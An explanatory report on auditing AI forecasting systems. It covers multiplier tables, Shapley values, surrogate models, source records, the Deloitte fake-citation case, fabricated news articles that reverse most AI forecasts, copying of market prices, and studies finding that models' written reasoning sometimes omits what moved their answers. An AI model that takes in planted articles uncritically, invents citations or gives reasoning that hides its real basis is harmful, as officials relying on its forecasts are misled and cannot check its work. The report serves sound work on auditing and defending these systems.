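Because AuditForecast records each step separately, the researchers could examine the steps after the questions had resolved, focusing on GPT-5.4's forecasts of share prices. The agent chose the same kind of model for the base probability 92% of the time, one that assumes a particular distribution of price changes. It was less consistent about the data, taking the expected size of the price movements sometimes from option prices, sometimes from past prices, and sometimes from a mixture. All three choices gave better Brier scores than the market price.

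To check the multipliers, a language model searched the web for what had happened between the forecast and the outcome. It judged that 73% of the factors had pushed the forecast in the right direction and that 66% of the multipliers were a reasonable size. The agent overstated factors much more often than it understated them. It captured most of the important factors it could have found, but missed some. For example, news of an Iran ceasefire drove a broad rise in the market. The agent often mentioned this news in its search summaries but included it as a factor in only about half of the share-price forecasts that resolved on 22 April.

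These percentages are rough, because the judge knew how prices had moved. Even when a factor rightly raises a forecast from 20% to 25%, the outcome will still be "no" three times out of four, and a judge who knows the outcome may mark the factor as wrong. The audit is more useful for showing what kinds of mistake to look for. A reader of the grain forecast has reason to suspect that the 3 is too high, and to check whether the agent read something important and left it out of the table.

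Repeated runs also give slightly different numbers. When the full procedure was run five times on each of 50 events, the standard deviation of the forecasts for an event averaged about 4 percentage points. If the grain forecast varied as much, 29% could easily have been 25% or 33%.

### A running estimate without a formula

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a less formal method, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, from April 2026. The language model keeps a short record of the current probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open, and rewrites it at each step. Although the method is called Bayesian, no formula connects one probability to the next.

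One question was whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run the forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% when the agent read that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the agent found the president's order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label, and it stayed there through several more searches. In the last step it fell to 28% without any new search result, because the model now gave weight to the site's use of fixed map images, which somebody would have to redraw. The site did not make the change in time. The model missed the point about map images in the other four runs, and the five forecasts averaged 57%.

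This record shows when the forecast moved and which evidence the model cited at the time, but not why the fixed images moved the forecast by 37 points rather than 10.

The method did well on 400 past questions from ForecastBench. Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. Keeping the record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2, but did not raise GPT-5.4's.

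He also tried explicit multiplication, which did worse than the running estimate. On 80 questions, a language model read each search result and rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. He used the ratio of the two ratings as the multiplier. The best version scored 65.7, against 70.4 for the running estimate and 63.1 for the starting value with no evidence. Asking the model for the ratio directly did even worse, because its answers were too large and often in the wrong direction. Search results also repeat one another, so plain multiplication counted the same evidence many times. To compensate, the best version raised every multiplier to the power 0.35, which turns a 3 into about 1.5.

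AuditForecast asks a model for multipliers directly and still improves its forecasts, which seems to conflict with Murphy's result. The most likely reason is that Murphy multiplied once for every search result, while AuditForecast starts from a calculated value and multiplies only for a few factors that have passed its checks. But the two projects used different questions, and neither tested the other's method. For now, a ministry should not assume that a table of multipliers is more accurate than a forecast in prose, although the table is easier to check.

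### Shapley values

An analyst can measure how much each input contributes to a statistical model's prediction by running the model with some of the inputs withheld. For example, an invented model predicts political violence from two inputs, a recent rise in violence (A) and the collapse of peace talks (B). For one district, it predicts 10 violent events next month with neither input, 20 with A alone, 14 with B alone and 30 with both.

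Inputs A and B together add 20 events, but A's share depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. If A goes first, it adds 10 and B adds the other 10. If B goes first, it adds 4 and A adds 16. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all possible orders, which gives (10 + 16)/2 = 13 for A and (4 + 10)/2 = 7 for B, for a total of 20. Equivalently, A alone adds 10, B alone adds 4, and having both adds an extra 6, which the method splits equally.

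For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players.

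Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three attractive properties of this division in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. The contributions always add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference prediction. An absent input has a contribution of zero. If developers change a model so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its Shapley value does not fall. The drawback is computing time, because the number of combinations doubles with each new input and passes a million at 20 inputs. SHAP, the usual method for calculating Shapley values, therefore relies on approximations for most models.

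Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to replace it with a reference value, such as the average of past years. The choice of reference can change the whole explanation, so the explanation has to state it. Higgs and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a neural network that estimated the world's average temperature. The explanation of the 2022 temperature highlighted land and the oceans of the middle latitudes when the reference was the late nineteenth century, but all the contributions were small when the reference was 2025. Both explanations were correct, but they compared 2022 with different periods. Likewise, a poor harvest may explain why a ban is more likely than in an average year, yet contribute nothing to the difference from last year if last year's harvest was just as bad.

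### Surrogate models

When a forecasting system combines many models that need different methods of explanation, an analyst can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the system's outputs, and explain the surrogate instead. A surrogate can cover the whole system or a single forecast. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) describes LIME, a popular method for single forecasts. LIME makes many small changes to the forecast's inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the original.

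The explanation is useless if the surrogate imitates the original system poorly, so the analyst has to measure the surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the original system's on cases that were not used to train either one. Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity also copies the system's mistakes.

Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, tested this approach at Amazon. Their system combined several kinds of model to forecast daily sales for 70 Walmart store departments. They trained a surrogate made of decision trees and measured the average size of the gap between its forecasts and the system's over 28 days. The gap was small, though larger for departments with erratic sales.

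Zhao and Ma then checked the explanations as well as the outputs. They added an artificial price effect of known size to the data, retrained the surrogate, and calculated how much the Shapley values attributed to that effect. The correlation with the true effect was 0.961. This is good evidence that the method can recover one simple effect, but they caution that it does not settle how to divide credit when inputs interact.

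The surrogate also had its own inputs, which the researchers chose because people could understand them, and it used fewer past sales figures than such systems normally do. This is a problem because two models can give nearly the same forecasts from different information. If a surrogate for the grain system had data on domestic prices but none on harvests, it might imitate the system very well, since prices and harvests move together, but its explanation would attribute the forecasts to prices alone.

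### Checking explanations against the weather

Weather models are a good place to test whether these methods find real relationships, because the physics of the atmosphere is much better understood than the causes of an export ban. Nobody knows those causes well enough to judge whether an explanation of a ban is right.

Many of the tests use sensitivity, which is how much the forecast would change after a tiny change to one input. Forecasters have long calculated sensitivities for conventional weather models by running the equations backwards from the forecast. They can calculate a neural network's sensitivities in a similar way and compare them with those of a conventional model. The forecast's sensitivity to an input is different from the input's contribution to the forecast. If this year's harvest is exactly average, it contributes nothing compared with an average year, even if a slightly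 worse harvest would change the forecast a great deal.

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four neural networks on the same simulation of a fluid heated from below. All four forecast it well, with relative errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. The researchers then compared each network's sensitivities with those of the simulation, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The networks averaged about 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. One of the two that averaged 0.3 was the second most accurate forecaster.

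Higgs and colleagues found something similar in three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simple model of convection. Their network forecast the system almost perfectly, but its sensitivities could differ most from the true ones in the calm regions where its forecasts were best. Small errors do not grow in those regions, so a network can rely on the wrong relationships and still forecast accurately. A grain model could have the same weakness if most of its record comes from quiet years, when almost any model would correctly predict no ban.

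Results for full-scale weather models are mixed. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), from CW3E, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, concerns a study of the cyclone Xynthia. According to Higgs and colleagues, the storm's strengthening traced back to the same narrow band of moist air in both the AI model and the conventional model in that study. They also describe a test in which GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold and lacked the sensitivity to upwind conditions that physics would lead one to expect.

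When no physical reference is available, researchers can delete the inputs that an explanation marks as important and see whether the forecast changes. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) applied this test to a small version of Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, for the storm that struck north-western Europe in October 1987. Removing the 1% of inputs with the highest scores distorted the result 3.31 times as much as removing a random 1%. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because almost any method that picked points near the storm would do better than a random choice, and the test covered only one storm.

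A map of contributions can also look convincing without proving much. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) explains an Aurora forecast of humidity over Zurich. The first map highlighted warm air to the south-east, and a second method marked similar areas. For a later forecast step, the important regions moved to western France and northern Spain, and the wind was blowing from there towards Zurich. Koprolin and colleagues nevertheless warn that the map's visual agreement with the warm air is not enough to establish a physical mechanism.

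The strongest evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity and seeing how its forecast changes. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found a pattern of activity in GraphCast that follows tropical cyclones. Amplifying the pattern made the predicted storms stronger, and reducing it made them weaker. This shows that the pattern affects the forecast rather than merely accompanying it. They also found patterns that followed the model's own grid rather than any weather.

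### What a contribution does not tell the reader

A language model chose the multipliers in the grain table by judgement. The table shows that the poor harvest tripled the odds, but not why it tripled them instead of doubling them. A rationale can support the multiplier with a count of past cases, as in the invented history of four bans. Without such a count, the table explains the final probability but leaves the multipliers unexplained. The table still helps, since an expert on harvests can dispute a multiplier of 3 more easily than an overall probability of 29%.

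Related inputs also distort Shapley values, which split the credit for shared information instead of counting it twice, as multiplying odds does. Suppose harvests and prices carry exactly the same information, and the model predicts 10 with neither and 20 with either or both. Each input then gets a Shapley value of 5, so the harvest looks half as important as it is. Treating harvests and prices as one input fixes both problems.

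Withholding related inputs one at a time also creates situations that could never occur. If the analyst replaces a ruined harvest with an average one but leaves grain prices at crisis levels, the model has to make a prediction for conditions unlike any in its training data. Mahendran and colleagues list this among the limits of current methods. They add that a small change to the data can completely change the explanation while barely changing the forecast.

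Even a correctly calculated contribution describes how an input affects the model's forecast, and officials can easily mistake it for a cause of the event itself. Rising domestic grain prices may raise the forecast probability of an export ban because they are a sign of shortage. If the supplier's government capped those prices, the forecast might fall, but the country would be just as short of grain and might be more likely to ban exports.

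### Whether a reader can reproduce the forecast

One way to test an explanation is to hide the forecast and see whether readers can work it out. If they can, the explanation is simulatable. A fair test gives one group the question and the evidence, and a second group the explanation as well. Both groups estimate the system's forecast, and the tester compares their average errors. If the second group does no better, it has learned nothing from the explanation about how the system turns evidence into a number.

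The tester also has to remove phrases that give the answer away. For example, the o3 report on Apple ends with an estimate of "slightly below an even chance". Anyone who read that would guess about 45%, even though the reasons before it do not lead to that number.

A reader with a calculator can reproduce AuditForecast's 19% for Apple from the printed inputs, but not its forecast for a baseball game between the Seattle Mariners and the St. Louis Cardinals. Seattle had won 11 of its 26 games and St. Louis 14 of 24. The report includes a formula for turning these records into Seattle's chance of winning, and lists a base probability of 47%, but the formula gives 34%. The report mentions an adjustment towards 50% because the season was young, but not how large it was. Starting from 34%, the report's multipliers would give Seattle a 43% chance instead of the published 56%, making St. Louis the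 favourite.

A harder version of the test changes one fact, such as telling the reader that the supplier's harvest was average after all. The reader removes the multiplier of 3 from the grain table and predicts that the forecast will fall from 29% to 12%, or to 8% if prices had risen only because of the harvest. If the system's forecast falls only to 27% when the tester gives it the same news, the table was a poor guide to how the system behaves.

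Passing the first version of the test shows only that the calculation is complete. The language model may have produced 29% first and then fitted the multipliers to it, so the stated steps may not be how it reached the number. The calculation would also give 29% if the report of a poor harvest were false.

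## Where the evidence came from

To check the report of a poor harvest, the ministry has to know where the system got it. Many systems provide a list of links, but a list such as the 212 sources behind the forecast about colds does not show which source supports which statement or which sources repeat one another.

### What a record of sources should contain

For the 29% forecast of an export ban, part of the record might look like this:

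| Document | Published | Retrieved | Claim it supports | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop bulletin, supplier's agriculture ministry | 3 Dec 2026 | 14 Dec 2026, 09:10 | The harvest is poor | The ministry's survey of farms |
| News agency report | 4 Dec 2026 | 14 Dec 2026, 09:12 | The harvest is poor | The crop bulletin |
| Newspaper article | 5 Dec 2026 | 14 Dec 2026, 09:12 | The harvest is poor | The news agency report |
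| Price index, supplier's statistics office | 8 Dec 2026 | 14 Dec 2026, 09:15 | Domestic grain prices are rising | The office's survey of traders |
| Text of the trade agreement | 12 May 2019 | 14 Dec 2026, 09:20 | The supplier has promised to keep exports open | The agreement itself |

The last column matters because three of the five documents repeat one survey. An agent that treated them as independent evidence and multiplied the odds by 3 for each would raise the forecast from the 10% base rate to 75%. Counting the survey once would raise it to only 25%. News articles often don't name their original source, but identical figures or quotations strongly suggest that they share one.

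The record should include the time of retrieval because a stated publication date can be wrong. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used 17.4 million news articles that a web crawler saved between June 2024 and September 2025. Their stated publication dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so the study used the crawler's dates instead. Pages also change, so the record should include a saved copy. If the supplier's ministry revises its crop bulletin on 20 December, only a saved copy will show whether the system misread the bulletin or correctly read an earlier version.

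A search that finds nothing can also be evidence. Suppose the supplier's government had published a draft decree by this point before 70% of its past export bans, and published one in 5% of the half-years without a ban. Finding no draft then multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.30/0.95 = 0.32, which lowers a forecast of 10% to 3.4%. This assumes the system searched the government's gazette. If it searched English-language news, which reports perhaps one such draft in ten, the multiplier is 0.93/0.995 = 0.93 and the forecast falls only to 9.4%. So the record has to list where the system looked as well as what it looked for.

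Developers can prompt a model to identify missing data rather than fill the gap with general commentary. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) includes one such prompt, written for a system that comments on prediction markets.

### Citations that do not exist or do not support the claim

In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the rules and IT system used to enforce conditions on welfare payments. A welfare academic contacted a journalist about a significant number of errors in the report, and the journalist then sent an enquiry, according to correspondence released by the department. The report cited books and papers that did not exist. The Australian Financial Review found more than a dozen fake references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court ruling, according to BusinessNow.mt.

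Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". They gave the tools the full source list and the draft citations. When they reviewed the output, they corrected some errors but missed others. The task looked clerical, and because it came after the analysis, an earlier check of the citations would not have caught these errors.

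Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool chain, which the original had not mentioned. It also agreed to refund part of the roughly $290,000 price, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. In its apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The disclosure was overdue, but it would not have helped readers of the first version find the false references, because it applies equally to every footnote.

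The Australian case is one of several. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, writes that a Deloitte report on health staffing for a Canadian province cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collects five cases in which material made up by AI reached official or semi-official documents.

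In the United States, a federal judge found that the Department of Health and Human Services had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The court also told the department to stop misinterpreting real studies in its invitations to apply for grants, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

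A program can catch most citations to nonexistent works by opening each link and looking up each title in a library catalogue. Misused studies are harder to catch because each claim has to be compared with its source, so the record should quote the passage that supports each claim. Another language model can make the initial comparison, but a person should read the passages behind the largest multipliers.

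The ministry can check a random sample of the remaining sources. If 11 of 212 sources do not support the claims attached to them, a sample of 20 would include at least one of the 11 about two times in three. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the ministry would have to check about 50.

### False news

An article can exist and support the claim but still be false. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested how a single fabricated news article affects a model's forecasts, using 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. When the model was given the article, 82% of the share-price forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way switched to the article's side. Some forecasts also change by chance, but when the share-price questions were run again without the article,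 only 17% of the comparable forecasts reversed.

The researchers also put a genuine article in the same position, because any new document might change a forecast. For share prices, the genuine article changed 22% of the decisions a user would make from the forecast, while the fabricated article changed 64%. The effect was weakest in sports, where 51% of opposing forecasts reversed, and strongest in politics, where 88% did. A question about an export ban is most like the political ones.

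These figures apply once the model has read the article. A simple system that searched once often missed it. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, from their published descriptions. These systems run many searches, which normally helps them, and they found the fabricated article in about 90% of runs. When the systems did their own searches on political questions, one reversed 63% of its forecasts that had contradicted the article, and the other reversed 74%.

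The researchers then had a language model read the rationale for each affected forecast. The invented event was the stated reason in 95% of the simple system's rationales, and in 77% and 80% of those from individual runs inside the two larger systems. Only 4–6% of the rationales contained any doubt that the event had happened. So a reader of most of these rationales would have learned what the forecast was based on, but would have had no warning that the event was invented.

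A system's rationale may express a doubt that had no effect on its forecast. In 29% of the affected runs, the supervisor agent in Bridgewater's design noted in its rationale that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the design lets the supervisor replace the average forecast only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the simple system read two fabricated articles that contradicted each other, 83% of its rationales mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction of the forecast.

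Asking the model to pick out false articles does not solve the problem either. Models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones, because their training data contains nothing about later events to check the passages against. At those rates, if one article in a hundred were false, only about 2% of the flagged articles would be false.

The system's track record might not reveal the harm done by the fabricated articles. Its share price forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time without the articles and 52% with them, a difference that chance could explain. But whoever wrote the articles largely decided which forecasts were right. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way.

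Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. Filtering out every passage that a model judged to be fabricated cut the share of reversals from 74% to 23%, but also removed about a third of the genuine passages. Dividing the news archive among separate runs, so that each article could reach only one, cut reversals from 82% to 14%. Neither defence held up against a more determined attacker. The second also requires control over the archive, which a system that searches the open web does not have.

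A source record does not by itself stop false articles from distorting a forecast. In Lu and Zhang's experiments, the same fabricated articles moved forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. More articles making the same claim moved the forecasts further. The three systems in the study used small models, and even without false news their Brier scores were worse than that of a constant forecast at the base rate, so the publisher's name may have more effect on larger models. Lu and Zhang recommend corroborating claims with independent sources of verified origin and widening the forecast's uncertainty when the sources disagree.

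The ministry can apply the same idea by hand. The claim about the harvest matters most to its forecast, since removing it would lower the forecast from 29% to 12%. Before the ministry spends money on a reserve, an official could check that claim with the embassy's agricultural attaché or against satellite estimates of the crop. A fabricated article wouldn't affect the satellite estimates, even if a hundred newspapers repeated it.

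### When the source is another forecast

An agent may also find someone else's forecast of the same event. The most common kind is a price on a prediction market, where a 30-cent contract that pays $1 if the event happens implies a probability of about 30%.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a 2025 post about ForecastBench, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that several language models copied the market prices in their prompts. The correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices was 0.994. Its forecasts matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and across all 122 they differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 ranked first among language models on these questions, ahead of several newer ones. The prices were typically ten days old when the forecasts were due, so a model with web access could have done better by looking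 up the current price.

Forecasters have good reason to use a market price. It combines the information of many people who lose money if they are wrong, and a forecaster who ignores it will often be less accurate. The superforecasters in ForecastBench also saw market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words company executives would use in calls with investors, and found that language models gave better-calibrated forecasts when they treated the price as a baseline to evaluate. A copied price may be the best answer available for a minister who wants one good number and has never looked at a market.

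A reader who already knows the price needs to know whether the AI system used it. Suppose the grain ministry knows that traders put the chance of an export ban at 30%, and the AI system also forecasts 30%. If the two forecasts were based on entirely separate evidence, each would have raised the odds by a factor of 3.86 from the 10% base rate, and together they would justify a forecast of 62%. If the system copied the price, the right figure is still 30%. An official who does not know which of these happened cannot tell whether the second forecast is strong confirmation or adds no new information.

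In the Financial Times's test on Federal Reserve decisions, the AI system only matched the market. The test went back to November 2024 and included controls to keep later information out. According to the system's rationales, as quoted by Good Judgment, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 meeting. Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. This disclosure is useful because a bond trader who already watches FedWatch would learn from it that the AI forecast contained little new information.

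Good Judgment draws a stronger conclusion, that a system anchored to the market must also repeat the market's mistakes. Its example is March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. But Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and chose the example after the outcome was known. The Financial Times's test also covers few decisions, because the Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year. An agent could also read the market price and depart from it when it had good reason, though the newspaper found that the one it tested lacked the judgement to do so.

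### Measuring what a forecast adds to the price

The simplest measure compares the Brier scores of forecasts and market prices on the same questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) did this for 527 entries in ForecastBench, including AI systems and groups of people. As of 11 August 2026, 442 entries scored significantly worse than the price they could have copied. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few of 527 entries would look better than the market by luck.

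Two entries came close, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when tested alone. They are also the two at the centre of the dispute over parity. Dominus argues that they should be tested without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable, but the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. The evidence that the best forecasters add something to the price is suggestive but not firm, and for most of the others it points the other way.

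A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any two competent forecasters will nearly agree. Questions with prices near 50% are a better test of copying, because independent forecasters have more room to differ.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* measures the added value in money. For each question, it bets $1 on whichever side is cheaper relative to the forecast. If a "yes" contract costs 40 cents and the forecast is 50%, the dollar buys 2.5 "yes" contracts. This bet returns $1.00 on average if the market's probability is right and $1.25 if the forecast is right. The bet would be the same for a forecast of 41% or 99%, so the returns show whether the forecaster disagrees with the market in the right direction, but not whether the size of the disagreement makes sense.

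A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still improve on it when the two are combined, if their errors differ. An analyst can test this by taking a weighted average of the forecast and the price, choosing the weights that would have given the best Brier score on past questions, and checking them on later ones. If the forecast gets no weight, a reader who has the price can ignore it. *Forecasting Future Language* found that combining a language model's forecast with the market price improved the predictions, though only for its narrow set of questions about investor calls.

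Many policy questions have no market, and for these a forecasting record earned with the help of market prices can be badly misleading. ForecastBench runs its baseline models twice on the same market questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. According to Dominus, their median score on the Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored about 71, while the score without the price was barely better than that of always answering 50%. These models had no web search, so an agent that can look for evidence should lose less accuracy when it has no price. If nobody is trading on the supplier's export policy, the grain ministry should ask the company for its system's scores on questions where it had no access to market prices or other people's forecasts.

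## Whether the written reasoning shows what moved the forecast

Most current AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out what most influenced a forecast, even though it looks like a record of how the system reached it. For example, an agent that has seen a market price may rely on it without mentioning it. Researchers have begun to measure how often such omissions happen in forecasting.

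### How an article can affect the number without appearing in the reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it carries out a long calculation on all the text so far, including the question, the articles and any reasoning it has already written. The intermediate results, called activations, are large sets of numbers that the reader never sees.

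This gives an article two ways to influence the final probability. Suppose the grain agent has read a report of a poor harvest and a betting price of 30%. It may write that the harvest makes an export ban more likely, and that sentence then feeds into the calculation of the probability. But the articles also feed into the calculation directly, so the betting price can affect the probability even if the agent writes at length about the harvest and never mentions the price.

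Training that rewards only the result does little to prevent the written reasoning from misrepresenting what moved the forecast. OpenForesight, a widely used set of forecasting questions, comes with a prompt that describes how the model will be scored on its answer and its stated probability. The score does not depend on whether the reasoning is a true account.

Written reasoning is better evidence of what produced an answer when the model can't do the task without it. If a model has to write down intermediate results to multiply two long numbers, its answer depends on them. A model may not need to write down such steps to make a forecast. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern about written reasoning to experiments from 2023, in which language models wrote convincing explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

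### Removing and inserting articles

If an article matters to a forecast, taking it away should change both the forecast and the reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting. The researchers work for either Eternis, which makes the model, or Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Each prompt contained a question and usually five news articles. The model gave a short answer, such as the name of the court that would hold a hearing, and the probability that this answer was right.

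The first test was an ablation, which means removing one input and running the system again. The researchers removed one article at a time from 354 questions, ran the model three times with the article and three times without it, and compared the average probabilities. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the average by more than 5 percentage points.

They then compared the reasoning texts by averaging two scores, one for shared words and one for similar sequences of characters. Because a model words its reasoning differently each time, they counted the reasoning as changed only if the texts written without the article differed from the three originals by more than the originals differed from one another. By this measure, the reasoning had not changed in 107 of the 460 cases (23%). Across all the removals, the rank correlation between the shift in the forecast and the change in the text was 0.22,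 where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means no relation.

The 23% is a rough figure, partly because replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses the meaning of a sentence but barely changes its wording. Some of the 460 shifts may also be due to chance. If the probability from a single run varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 5 points 22% of the time even with nothing removed. These chance shifts would tend to look like hidden influences, because the forecast moved and the reasoning did not. The test can also undercount influential articles, because it misses any that change the model's answer but leave its confidence the same.

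Unchanged reasoning can also be true but incomplete. If three articles report the poor harvest and the researchers remove one, the forecast may fall a little while the reasoning still correctly mentions the harvest. The reasoning then leaves out how much weight the evidence had, which is a less serious fault than giving a false reason.

In the second test, the researchers inserted a misleading article, written by another language model, into each of 489 prompts. A language model then judged whether the reasoning mentioned the article.

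| What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The article moved the forecast, and the reasoning mentioned it | 81.2% |
| The article moved the forecast, and the reasoning did not mention it | 2.5% |
| The reasoning mentioned the article, but the forecast resisted it | 14.7% |
| Neither | 1.6% |

In only 12 of the 409 questions on which the article moved the forecast (2.9%), none of the three reasoning texts mentioned it. This figure is not directly comparable with the 23% in the ablation test, because a mention in any one of the three texts was enough, and a mention is easier to achieve than a measurable change in the whole text. When Sarfati and colleagues counted each text separately, the share that did not mention the article rose to 3.8%.

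Both results suggest that the written reasoning will usually mention a striking new claim, as with the invented events in Zhang and Stadie's experiments. But it is unlikely to show how much each of several ordinary articles contributed to the forecast. A structured report with a multiplier for each factor at least gives a figure that someone can test.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

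Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, answer without any reasoning. They inserted an empty reasoning section into the prompt, so the model had to write its answer next. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. This agreement is closer than it may seem, because ordinary runs often disagree with one another too. In the smaller model, at most 66% of runs gave the most common answer, even at the setting with the least random variation.

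The stated confidence hardly depended on the reasoning either. The rank correlation between confidence stated with reasoning and without it was 0.90 on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

The researchers could predict where reasoning would help. They used entropy to measure how the model's probability was spread over several candidate answers before any reasoning. Entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of candidate *i*. *H* is 0 if one answer has all the probability, and ln 4 = 1.39 if four answers are equally likely. The table divides the questions into three equal groups.

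| Spread of the candidate answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

The articles contained the right answer for 5% of the questions in the group with high spread, against 16% in the group with low spread. A long chain of thought can't make up for missing evidence, and an official who sees several pages of reasoning should not assume that the question was considered more carefully.

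When a model reaches its answer before writing out its reasoning, a reader can't assume that the answer came from the written steps, or that an error in one of them would have changed it. The answer can still be a good one, since the model has already read the articles, and the reasons it then writes may be the real ones. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and then correctly list the symptoms that led to the diagnosis.

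These tests gave the model all its articles at the start. An agent that searches as it goes uses its written notes to choose the next query, so its reasoning affects what evidence it finds. The text may therefore have more influence during the search than in the final step, when the agent turns the evidence into a number.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to estimate whether the forecaster's answer would turn out to be right. The simplest kind averages the activations over the whole text to get a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

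*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The second line turns the total into a probability. Training on questions with known outcomes sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* but does not change the forecasting model. The probes that gave the main results combined the activations in more complicated ways but worked on the same principle.

When the researchers removed or inserted an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of cases. The rank correlation between the sizes of the two changes was 0.57, compared with 0.22 for the reasoning text. In the 107 removals that left the reasoning unchanged, the probe's estimate moved by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and it moved in the same direction as the stated probability 79% of the time.

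Comparing 0.57 with 0.22 makes the probe look somewhat better than it should, because 0.57 covers removals and insertions and 0.22 covers only removals. The researchers also call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong. The probe shows that the model's internal state changed, but not which article changed it or whether any sentence in the reasoning is false. An auditor who has already removed an article and rerun the model can see from the new forecast, without the probe, that the article mattered.

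The probe may be more useful for calibration. The small model was overconfident. When it stated a probability of about 93%, its answers were right 70% of the time, and at 75% they were right only 44% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues measured the expected calibration error by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and averaging the gaps between each group's average probability and its share of right answers, with larger groups given more weight. The error was 9.3 percentage points for the stated probabilities and 4.4 for the probe. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it was 28.7 points for the stated probabilities and 5.4 with a probe, and for GLM-4.5-Air, it was 25.5 and 10.2.

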